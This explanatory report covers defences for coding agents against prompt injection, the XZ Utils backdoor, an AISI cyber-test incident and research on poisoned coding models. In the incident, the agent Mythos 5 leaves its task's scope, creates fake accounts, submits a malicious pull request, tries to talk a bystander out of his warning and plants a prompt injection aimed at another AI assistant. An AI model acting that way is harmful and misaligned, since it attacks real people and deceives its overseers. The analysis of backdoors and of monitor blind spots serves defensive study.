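These systems can check a recipient against the user's request, which may name the recipient or the bill where the agent will find it. They can also check whether a path is in a permitted folder or an amount is within a range. But when a user asks an agent to fix the dates on invoices, the agent has to write the code itself, so the system has no expected code to compare it with.

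Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a system that checks arguments that determine whom or what a call affects, such as the path in a file write. It checks each of these arguments against both the user's request and the source of the value. The system treats the text written to the file as content, which the agent may compose from anything it has read. The researchers ran 200 synthetic attacks, each of which changed one argument.

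| Argument the attack changed | Attacks | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, participant, path, web address or attachment | 134 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Date of an event | 8 | 0 |
| Email subject, event description or text of a file | 24 | 24 |

All eight attacks on the text of a file got through. Ameur and colleagues had said that their defence did not cover harmful text sent to a permitted destination, and they note that the overall success rate of 12% depends on how many such attacks the benchmark contains. The zeros are also a best case, because the benchmark supplied correct information about what the user wanted and which documents contained planted text.

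The results for database queries show that rules can check some kinds of text. Queries follow a strict grammar, so a program can parse them and reject any that would delete records when the user only asked to read them. Source code has a grammar too, but ordinary edits delete lines, open files and change access permissions. A rule against deleting code would therefore block routine cleanup, and a rule that protected every permission check would stop the company from moving one to a different file.

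Other systems have the same limit. Fan and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harmful text inside a permitted content argument. Shivakumar and colleagues place "labeling of arbitrary content" outside the scope of their paper. ToolFence would probably have to leave the text of a source file unconstrained, since new code appears in neither the request nor the output of an earlier tool. Requiring a match would block the date fix as well as the deletion of the administrator check.

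### Would tracking data sources be enough?

A filter can stop some prompt injection attacks by tracking where an agent's data came from, without analyzing the code the agent writes. *Tether* (2026) includes a sample rule that blocks an agent from writing to a trusted file after it has taken in less trusted data, unless the file has low confidentiality. If the agent had deleted the administrator check because of instructions on a web page, such a rule could have stopped the edit.

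The same rule could also block the date fix if the agent had looked up the date format on a public website. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating everything derived from outside data as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It adds that the labels can disappear when a model paraphrases, combines or rewrites its inputs, which coding agents do constantly.

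A value from a trusted source can still be wrong for the task. Ameur and colleagues built 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted company material. In one, the user asked the agent to email their manager, and the agent took the legal team's address from the staff directory. A check on sources alone allowed all 50. Also comparing the values with the user's request blocked all 50 and still allowed 50 matching legitimate tasks. But this comparison only works if the request includes a value to compare, and the request to fix the dates doesn't include one for the code.

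Tracking helps even less when the agent itself is the source of the harm. Nikolaou and colleagues' labelling scheme gives the highest level of trust to values that the planning model writes directly into its program, and the lowest to anything from the quarantined model. If either model wrote both edits to src/invoices.py, the two edits would get the same level of trust, so the labels cannot separate the date fix from the deletion.

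ToolFence can mark a value as invented by the agent and treats that as a reason to refuse a payment recipient. The same rule applied to code would block nearly everything a coding agent writes.

Research on these defences mostly concerns attacks from outside. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports a system that kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% in its four main tests, but the paper counts an attack as successful only if untrusted outside text caused the action. The deletion of the administrator check would not count if the agent did it by mistake, to make a test pass or to pursue its own goal. It also would not count if a malicious employee had asked for it, because the system treats the user's request as trusted.

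Agenra has an optional approval step that could connect a permission system to a content check. A reviewer approves one call with its exact arguments, and the approval works only once, for that call. If the company required this approval for edits to src/invoices.py, the agent could not show the reviewer one version and write another. But Agenra checks only that the approval exists and matches the call, so the reviewer would still have to notice that the administrator check was missing.

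## XZ Utils and the AISI test: two malicious contributions to open-source software

Agenra's approval step leaves the final judgement to a reviewer, and open-source projects work in much the same way. Anyone can read a project's code and propose changes, but only the maintainers can merge them. In 2024, someone who could already merge changes to XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools, put a backdoor into it that reached two public releases. In July 2026, an AI agent that the British government was testing proposed a malicious change to a project where it was unknown, and the maintainer rejected the change.

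### XZ Utils: a backdoor from someone with commit rights

Many Linux systems include XZ's compression library, liblzma. The backdoor in it targeted SSH, the usual way to log in to a server from another computer. OpenSSH, the standard SSH software, doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) modify OpenSSH to work with another part of the system that depends on liblzma. A change to a compression library could therefore affect who gets into a server.

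Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor because SSH logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. He timed a rejected login at about 0.8 seconds with the compromised library and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to the XZ project and published his findings on 29 March. The two compromised releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had come out in late February and on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

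| Time in 2024 | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before each release | Commit rights, meaning permission to add code directly | The committer had them |
| Before each release | Diffs in the repository | Most of the backdoor was there, disguised as test files, but a line needed to start it was not |
| After 5.6.0 | Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors | It reported errors, and 5.6.1 contained workarounds for them |
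| February and March | Trial versions of Linux distributions | Few distributions had adopted the new releases, and mostly in pre-release versions |
| March | Freund's investigation of slow logins | He found the backdoor |

The backdoor caused the Valgrind errors, along with crashes on some systems, because it relied on a wrong assumption about the program's memory layout. The errors were a real warning, but the committer who had the authority to deal with them had apparently also caused them. That committer discussed "fixes" on several mailing lists and then adjusted the code.

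Freund considered whether an intruder had taken over the committer's system, but thought this less likely given several weeks of activity and the public discussion of the fixes. He reported the backdoor to Debian's security team and a mailing list for distributions rather than to the XZ project, where he might have reported an ordinary bug.

Ordinary checks on where a change came from would not have helped. Larry McVoy noticed the 2003 attempt on Linux because the change lacked a record of approval, but the XZ changes came from an account authorized to make them. In the discussion that followed Freund's post, Liguori (2024) concluded that the attacker also had the key for signing releases. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved a file, so it would have made the compromised releases look genuine. Liguori no longer trusted the older releases either. In another reply,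 Delalande (2024) hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

### Why the repository's diffs did not show everything that shipped

Distributions often build a program from a release archive, a compressed file that the project prepares for download, rather than from the repository where developers review changes. An archive usually contains extra files that help the software build on different systems, so a mismatch with the repository isn't suspicious in itself.

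The line that started the XZ backdoor was in the archives but not in the repository. GitHub also offered a download that it apparently generated from the repository, and Freund noted that this version lacked the line. Two people could therefore download what looked like the same source code from the same release page and get different software. In 2011, someone exploited a similar gap by putting a backdoor in a download of the file-transfer server vsFTPd.

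The repository contained the rest of the XZ backdoor in compressed files that a person cannot read as text. A reviewer who read every diff would have seen new test data and no code that ran it. Freund noted that none of the tests in 5.6.0 used these files. A careful reviewer might have asked why, though unused test data does not prove an attack.

Ken Thompson (1984) raised the general problem much earlier in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horses. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Thompson's modified compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, as *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* explains. It also copied its malicious code into each new version of the compiler it compiled. The source code of both programs could then be clean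 while every copy that people ran was compromised.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the low-level instructions inside a processor, where a backdoor would be harder still to find.

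The XZ attacker changed the build instructions in the release archive, not the compiler, and anyone who compared the archive with the repository could have found the extra line. Even Thompson's compiler attack can be detected. David A. Wheeler showed in his PhD dissertation that people can rebuild a suspect compiler from its source using a second, independent compiler and check whether the result matches the original. But both comparisons require someone to examine the finished software as well as the source.

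The XZ project had trusted the person who apparently planted the backdoor, which makes it an awkward case for Thompson's suggestion that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". Freund succeeded by measuring the software as it ran, which is a different check from reading source code. This worked because the backdoor slowed logins. Without that delay, he would have had less reason to look.

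The same gap can affect a company that uses coding agents. Reviewing an agent's edits in version control covers the shipped software only if the company builds it from the reviewed code. Suppose the developers of the invoicing software read every change to src/invoices.py, but the agent can also alter the script that packages each release. They could approve a file with the administrator check intact and still ship a version without it. To rely on diff review, the company has to protect the build process and review changes to it just as closely.

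### AISI's test: a pull request from a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must break in and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

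The agents reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The internet permission had the same weakness as the rule that allows all writes under src, because it covered both downloading a tool and sending malicious code to someone else's project.

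In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge inside the simulated network. It then found that a machine there contacted GitHub, and searched the site for a project that the machine might download software from. It chose a network scanner called myNetwork. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project's developers had no link to the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious pull request to the project and used a second fake account to support it.

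| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| AISI's limits on internet access | AISI allowed open access |
| The developers' cyber classifiers | AISI had switched them off |
| GitHub's sign-up checks | The agent got past them |
| A bystander's look at the pull request | He warned publicly that it contained malware |
| The bystander's own tests | Running the code in isolation and asking an AI model confirmed his suspicion |
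| The maintainer's decision | The maintainer refused the change |
| AISI's network monitoring | It flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff then found the pull request |

The bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. Reuters (2026) reports that he was looking for open-source projects to improve his CV after more than 20 rejections for summer internships. The agent used its two accounts to insist that his warning was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. This convinced him that he had been right. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the update "for security reasons".

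A Claude model therefore helped catch code another Claude model had written. This is encouraging for AI review, but Demir already suspected the code and asked about it specifically. In routine review, an AI reviewer has to find a malicious change among hundreds of ordinary ones without that hint.

Running the code was also risky. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to Demir's sandbox during his test. If he had run the same code on his everyday computer, the agent might have reached his files and passwords. Demir also found that the agent had left a prompt injection in a second project, aimed at the maintainer's AI coding assistant. A team that uses AI to review outside contributions has to expect such instructions in the material the AI reads.

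AISI discovered the pull request separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also suspended internal access to its most capable models.

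The monitoring detected the route the data took, not the harmful code. If the agent had used only an ordinary connection to GitHub, the alert might never have gone off. The monitoring was also slow, as agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring, and that a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now adding such a system and tightening its network controls.

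AISI's summary gives no time for the maintainer's refusal, so the network alert may have come before or after it. The diagram shows the pull request and Demir's warning within a single run of 34.5 hours, so he spotted the problem in less than a day and a half. He must have posted the warning before the alert or within an hour after it, because the agent was still running when it replied to him and AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert.

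### How far the test conditions explain the attack

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it observed only a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agent had internet access, a hacking task and no cyber classifiers, a combination the public does not get with these models. AISI also cannot be certain when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. Its investigation found no real-world harm from the incident.

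In some runs, agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one by mistake, which made the intended solution appear to be off limits. This also contributed to the behaviour, but AISI says it does not fully explain it, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

Some commentators put more of the blame on the set-up. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and argued that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI concedes part of this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

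AISI researchers later tested how much difference clearer information would have made. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the agent submitted the pull request. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

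The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they gave it the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

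The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, which supports Schneier's view that the rules were too loose. But 12% is a high failure rate for a direct instruction, so better wording alone would not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would often appear in the user's request or the system prompt, where the agent might follow it more reliably.

In a broader evaluation, the researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer.

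| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but far more of their runs included a suspicion that someone was testing the model's alignment. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs did. The researchers therefore can't determine how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because 89% of its runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

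When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. External barriers were much of what stopped a model like Mythos 5, and a more capable model might get past them.

The investigation also found a problem with monitoring a model's reasoning, which Trębacz and colleagues recommend for catching hidden intent. Mythos 5 often justified the attack on the grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One of its reasons was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour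 because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

A reviewer who examines the code doesn't depend on that reasoning. The pull request to myNetwork was malicious whether or not the agent believed the maintainer was a real person. But the reviewer may also read the explanation submitted with a change, and Demir nearly accepted one.

### Trust, time and the checks that worked

The XZ committer could add code directly and apparently could also sign releases. The agent in AISI's test had new accounts with no standing, so it needed the maintainer's approval. That requirement gave Demir time to object, and it left the decision to someone who had not written the code.

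It also affected what happened after the first alarm. In both cases, whoever wrote the harmful code responded with a supposed fix. The XZ committer worked around the Valgrind errors and published another compromised release. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent claimed that the suspicious code was an accident and replaced it with code that was also malicious. The maintainer still had to accept the new version, so the agent could not resolve the issue itself. A team should therefore have someone other than the author decide whether a flag is resolved, and review the revised code from scratch.

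A coding agent inside a company is often more like the XZ committer than the stranger on GitHub. The team expects the agent's changes and has given it permissions, which in auto mode can include pushing straight to the main branch. The outcome at myNetwork is therefore reassuring only for teams that require someone else to approve the agent's work.

It took about a month after the first compromised XZ release for someone to discover the backdoor, compared with less than a day and a half for the malicious pull request. Part of the difference is that anyone could read the pull request, while a crucial part of the XZ backdoor never appeared in the repository. The slow adoption of new XZ releases limited the damage in the meantime. When distributions try out software before giving it to most of their users, there is more time for someone to notice a problem, even if nobody is looking for a backdoor.

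Neither discovery came from a planned security review. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, was looking into slow logins, and Demir was looking for projects to put on his CV. AISI's monitoring was a deliberate security measure, but Tor traffic triggered it, and people then had to read the agent's activity to find the malicious code. AISI judged that several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them.

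It is hard to judge from these cases how dependable that vigilance is. We know about both because somebody noticed them, and we can't compare them with backdoors that nobody has found. Measuring a detection rate requires experiments in which researchers plant harmful changes and count how many the reviewers catch.

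## Coding models trained to write harmful code

The agent that attacked myNetwork had a hacking task and open internet access, but a coding model could also produce harmful code during routine work if someone has tampered with its training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. An attacker can poison a dataset by planting harmful examples in it before other people use it for training, or poison a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a trained model. Either can lead a coding agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, among other malicious actions. The paper comes from Microsoft Defender's researchers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

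Minnich and colleagues focus on post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned to predict text from a huge general collection (pretraining) and train it on smaller sets of examples, such as records of agents fixing bugs. Many companies do some post-training themselves on open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Suppose the company that makes the invoicing software downloads such a model and trains it further on a public set of coding tasks. It now has to trust the model's publisher and the dataset's contributors, much as it already trusts the people who write its software packages.

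A poisoned model is what NIST describes as a trojan, which looks normal until a condition called the trigger occurs. Microsoft describes this as a conditional instruction the model has learned. Researchers also call it a backdoor, although it is stored in the model's weights and not in code.

Ordinary tests rarely include the condition that triggers the harmful code. If it arises in one task out of 100,000, a company that tries the model on 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of encountering it even once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors in model checkpoints survive standard functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job.

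### From the 2024 "sleeper agents" to coding agents

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code under one condition and code with exploitable flaws under another. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases the training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, their results show that it can persist but not how often it would arise by itself.

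Those models only wrote text, whereas an agent can also act on what it writes. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn each into a command-line agent. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally. The attack still worked some of the time when the poisoned share was 200 times smaller.

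Zhang also found that the attack succeeded more often on bigger models. But the largest had only 4 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the far larger models in commercial products.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) tested poisoned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters inside three existing coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Pi). The supervised part of the training needed only one data-centre GPU. To measure how well the attack stayed hidden, the researchers compared each poisoned model with its clean version on two coding benchmarks. If the scores match, a company choosing a model by its benchmark scores gets no warning. They also distinguished attempted attacks from completed ones, since a poisoned model may try to run a harmful command and get it wrong.

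An attacker may not need to train a model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack in which researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a model. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so a company's own models are also exposed.

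In the experiments by Zhang and the Lazarus team, the harm is a command that the agent runs during its session. A sandbox can contain such a command, and Claude Code's classifier would usually review it. The closest match to the deleted administrator check is in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE. Its author made several models that repair security flaws correctly in normal projects but, in one particular project, also insert an unrequested line into an otherwise correct repair. The added line was harmless, and the author found such models very simple to make.

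That repair would pass a test for the flaw, because it removes the flaw. The demonstration doesn't show how well a model could hide a line that does real damage from a reviewer who might ask what the line was for.

### Finding a poisoned model

Defences have also improved since 2024. TechForge (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had developed a scan for poisoned open-weight models that requires no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scan looks for memorised material that the model leaks and for unusual patterns in how it processes its input. In November, Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could pick out the edited weights in a Lazarus model if asked to look.

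Reliable detection still requires the original weights. Comparing a model with its original can expose the Lazarus edits because they make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary further training changes weights broadly. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

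The comparison also assumes that the original was clean. In Zhang's experiment, the pretraining data was poisoned, so the first finished version of the model already had the backdoor and there was no clean copy to compare it with. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoned code models could keep their hidden behaviour even after further training on clean data.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that signatures and records of a model's origin don't establish that the model behaves safely. The signing key in the XZ case had the same weakness.

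### Has anyone found one in use?

These experiments leave little doubt that someone can build a coding model with a hidden harmful behaviour, but there is not much evidence on whether attackers have done so. Zhang, AISLE and the *Kerkoporta* researchers all made the models they tested, so their results don't show what attackers have done. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not observed attackers using Lazarus. This is useful evidence because Microsoft monitors a great many systems, but it covers only one technique, which Microsoft had only just published.

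A poisoned model in real use might also go unrecognised. If the developers of the invoicing software found the administrator check missing, they would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, since coding agents make many. To show that the model was poisoned, they would have to work out which condition triggers the deletion and reproduce it.

Finding a weakness that resembles a planted backdoor wouldn't prove that someone tampered with a code model. *Securing Code Understanding* studies similar weaknesses, which it calls natural backdoors, that arise in models trained normally, without poisoning.

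There are also reasons to expect few cases so far. The attacker has to get the victim to adopt the model or dataset and then wait for the condition to occur, whereas a prompt injection can work the same day. For models that a large developer trains and hosts itself, the attacker would also need access to the developer's data or systems. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its own models to be low. That assessment doesn't apply to a checkpoint that a company downloads from an unknown publisher.

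### Do ordinary models sabotage code unprompted?

A third possibility is that a model sabotages code without having been poisoned or asked to. In November 2026, several users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work.

Breunig (2026) explains in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that two of Anthropic's own decisions made the suspicion easier to believe. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). While training it, Anthropic limited its progress in skills that could speed up AI development, so in those areas it performs at about the level of the company's Opus 5.5. Anthropic had also given the earlier Fable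 5 safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research without any sign to the user. The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and tests, and reversed the decision after criticism.

In both cases the company decided to limit the model's help, so neither is evidence that a model chose to harm its user's code. But the Fable 5 episode does show that a provider can make a model worse at one kind of work in a way users can't see while using it.

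Breunig also offers a more ordinary explanation, that a proactive model can look like a saboteur when it does things its user didn't want. He warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model that receives an angry message about a ruined project may well confess, whether or not the confession is true.

Some of the failures are real. According to Anthropic's system card, which Kowalski cites, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. But this figure counts only the tests where the model gave up, not any where it sabotaged the work by putting something harmful in it.

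Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers unprompted harm more generally. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from Anthropic's earlier rating of very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after learning of incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating concerns catastrophes, so it is of limited use to a team that wants to know how many of its agent's next 10,000 changes will contain something harmful.

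In the Risk Report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in every situation. It also expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly only in some situations, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Like a planted backdoor, such behaviour would be hard to find because it appears only under certain conditions.

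Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. After a first search missed one of them, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in those records, but it is little evidence about harmful edits, because an agent can delete a permission check without using the internet, which the scan was not designed to detect.

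A clean test result would also leave room for doubt. If a developer runs 1,000 coding tasks and finds no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by a standard statistical estimate, or 30 harmful changes in 10,000 tasks.

The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, the audits understate the risk by an amount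 that people outside the company cannot determine.

The AISI incident is the clearest case of a model writing malicious code for real people without being told to, but it happened in a hacking exercise. On this evidence, a team doing routine software work has more reason to worry about its agent's mistakes and overeager edits than about deliberate sabotage. Sabotage is still possible, and the same review can catch all three.

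### What a poisoned model means for a filter

A poisoned model can do harm using only tools that the filter permits. If its trigger condition occurs while the agent is fixing the invoice dates, the model can delete the administrator check with a write to src that the filter's rule allows.

Defences against prompt injection don't help either, because the attacker influenced the model during training, perhaps months earlier, and the session need not contain any injected text. The condition can be something harmless, so a scanner that looks for planted instructions may find nothing. A rule that blocks writes after the agent has read untrusted data doesn't apply if the agent has read only the company's own files.

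Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's advice on Lazarus combines checks on the model with limits on what the agent can do. The table shows how that advice applies to the deleted administrator check.

| Defence | Would it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's weights with the original | Only if someone altered the model after a clean version existed |
| Test the model for hidden triggers | Only if a test meets the condition |
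| Give the agent only the permissions it needs | No, because it needs to edit this file |
| Run the agent's code in a sandbox and restrict network traffic | No, because the harm comes after the company deploys the code |
| Require a person to approve high-impact tool calls | Only if edits to this file count as high-impact |

Microsoft's examples of high-impact calls are running commands and changing permissions. An ordinary file edit does neither, even when it removes a permission check from the company's own product. The limits on the agent are still worth having because they address the kind of attack that Zhang and the Lazarus team demonstrated, in which the model immediately runs a harmful command.

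The company has to examine the code to find harmful edits. Anthropic's Risk Report lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by models inside Anthropic. An AI reviewer should probably not run on the same checkpoint that wrote the code, since both copies would have the same hidden behaviour.

A backdoor written by a poisoned coding model is easier to catch in review than the one Ken Thompson's compiler added, because the compiler added it after anyone would have read the source. When a model edits src/invoices.py, the missing administrator check is visible in the diff, and a reviewer can notice it without knowing how the model was trained.

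## Experiments on people reviewing code changes

A reviewer can read the whole diff and still miss the deleted administrator check. In two experiments led by Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich, developers reviewed code with planted security flaws. When nobody had mentioned security, between 3% and 65% of them found a given flaw. Briefly asking developers to look for security problems raised the rate a great deal, but checklists added no measurable benefit.

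### Flaws that reviewers miss until someone warns them

For the first experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people, most of whom worked in software. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays that failed to check some user input. About half the participants got a version open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's input changes the commands that a program sends to its database. The rest got a version that accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so a user could benefit unfairly by entering a negative one. The change contained everything a reviewer needed to spot either flaw.

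The researchers presented the study as one about code review in general. After the first review, they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let anyone who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

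Some reviewers missed the flaw because they weren't thinking about security. Almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it when they looked again after a warning, and most of them said they had needed a reminder. Other reviewers didn't know what to look for. The warning helped only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked number, and some participants mistook an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted for the vulnerability.

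The experiment had no group that reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Real reviewers also never get a warning this reliable, because nobody knows in advance that a particular change contains a flaw.

Reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or usually considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

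Developers seem to overestimate how much attention they give to security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022, *Software Security during Modern Code Review*) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on in a review, and only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Most respondents worked for companies or projects that expected them to ensure security, but 122 said they got no recognition for doing so in reviews.

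Records of real reviews are consistent with these experiments. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. The low share doesn't prove that reviewers missed much, since most changes may have had no security problem to discuss.

### An instruction helps, but a checklist adds little

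The second experiment tested the effect of a reminder by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 people review 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

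The researchers told all participants to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group got no further guidance. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and got a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 items adapted from a longer OWASP checklist, and the other had seven, all relevant to this change. Both included items that pointed towards the two flaws.

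| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| All | 150 | 55 (37%) | 80 (53%) |

Across the four groups, 92 people found at least one vulnerability, including 43 who found both, while the other 58 found neither. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both vulnerabilities before reading the checklist.

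Braz and colleagues report that reviewers given any of the security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares finds per miss in each group. The detection rate, averaged over the two flaws, rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half, with an instruction that takes almost no effort to give.

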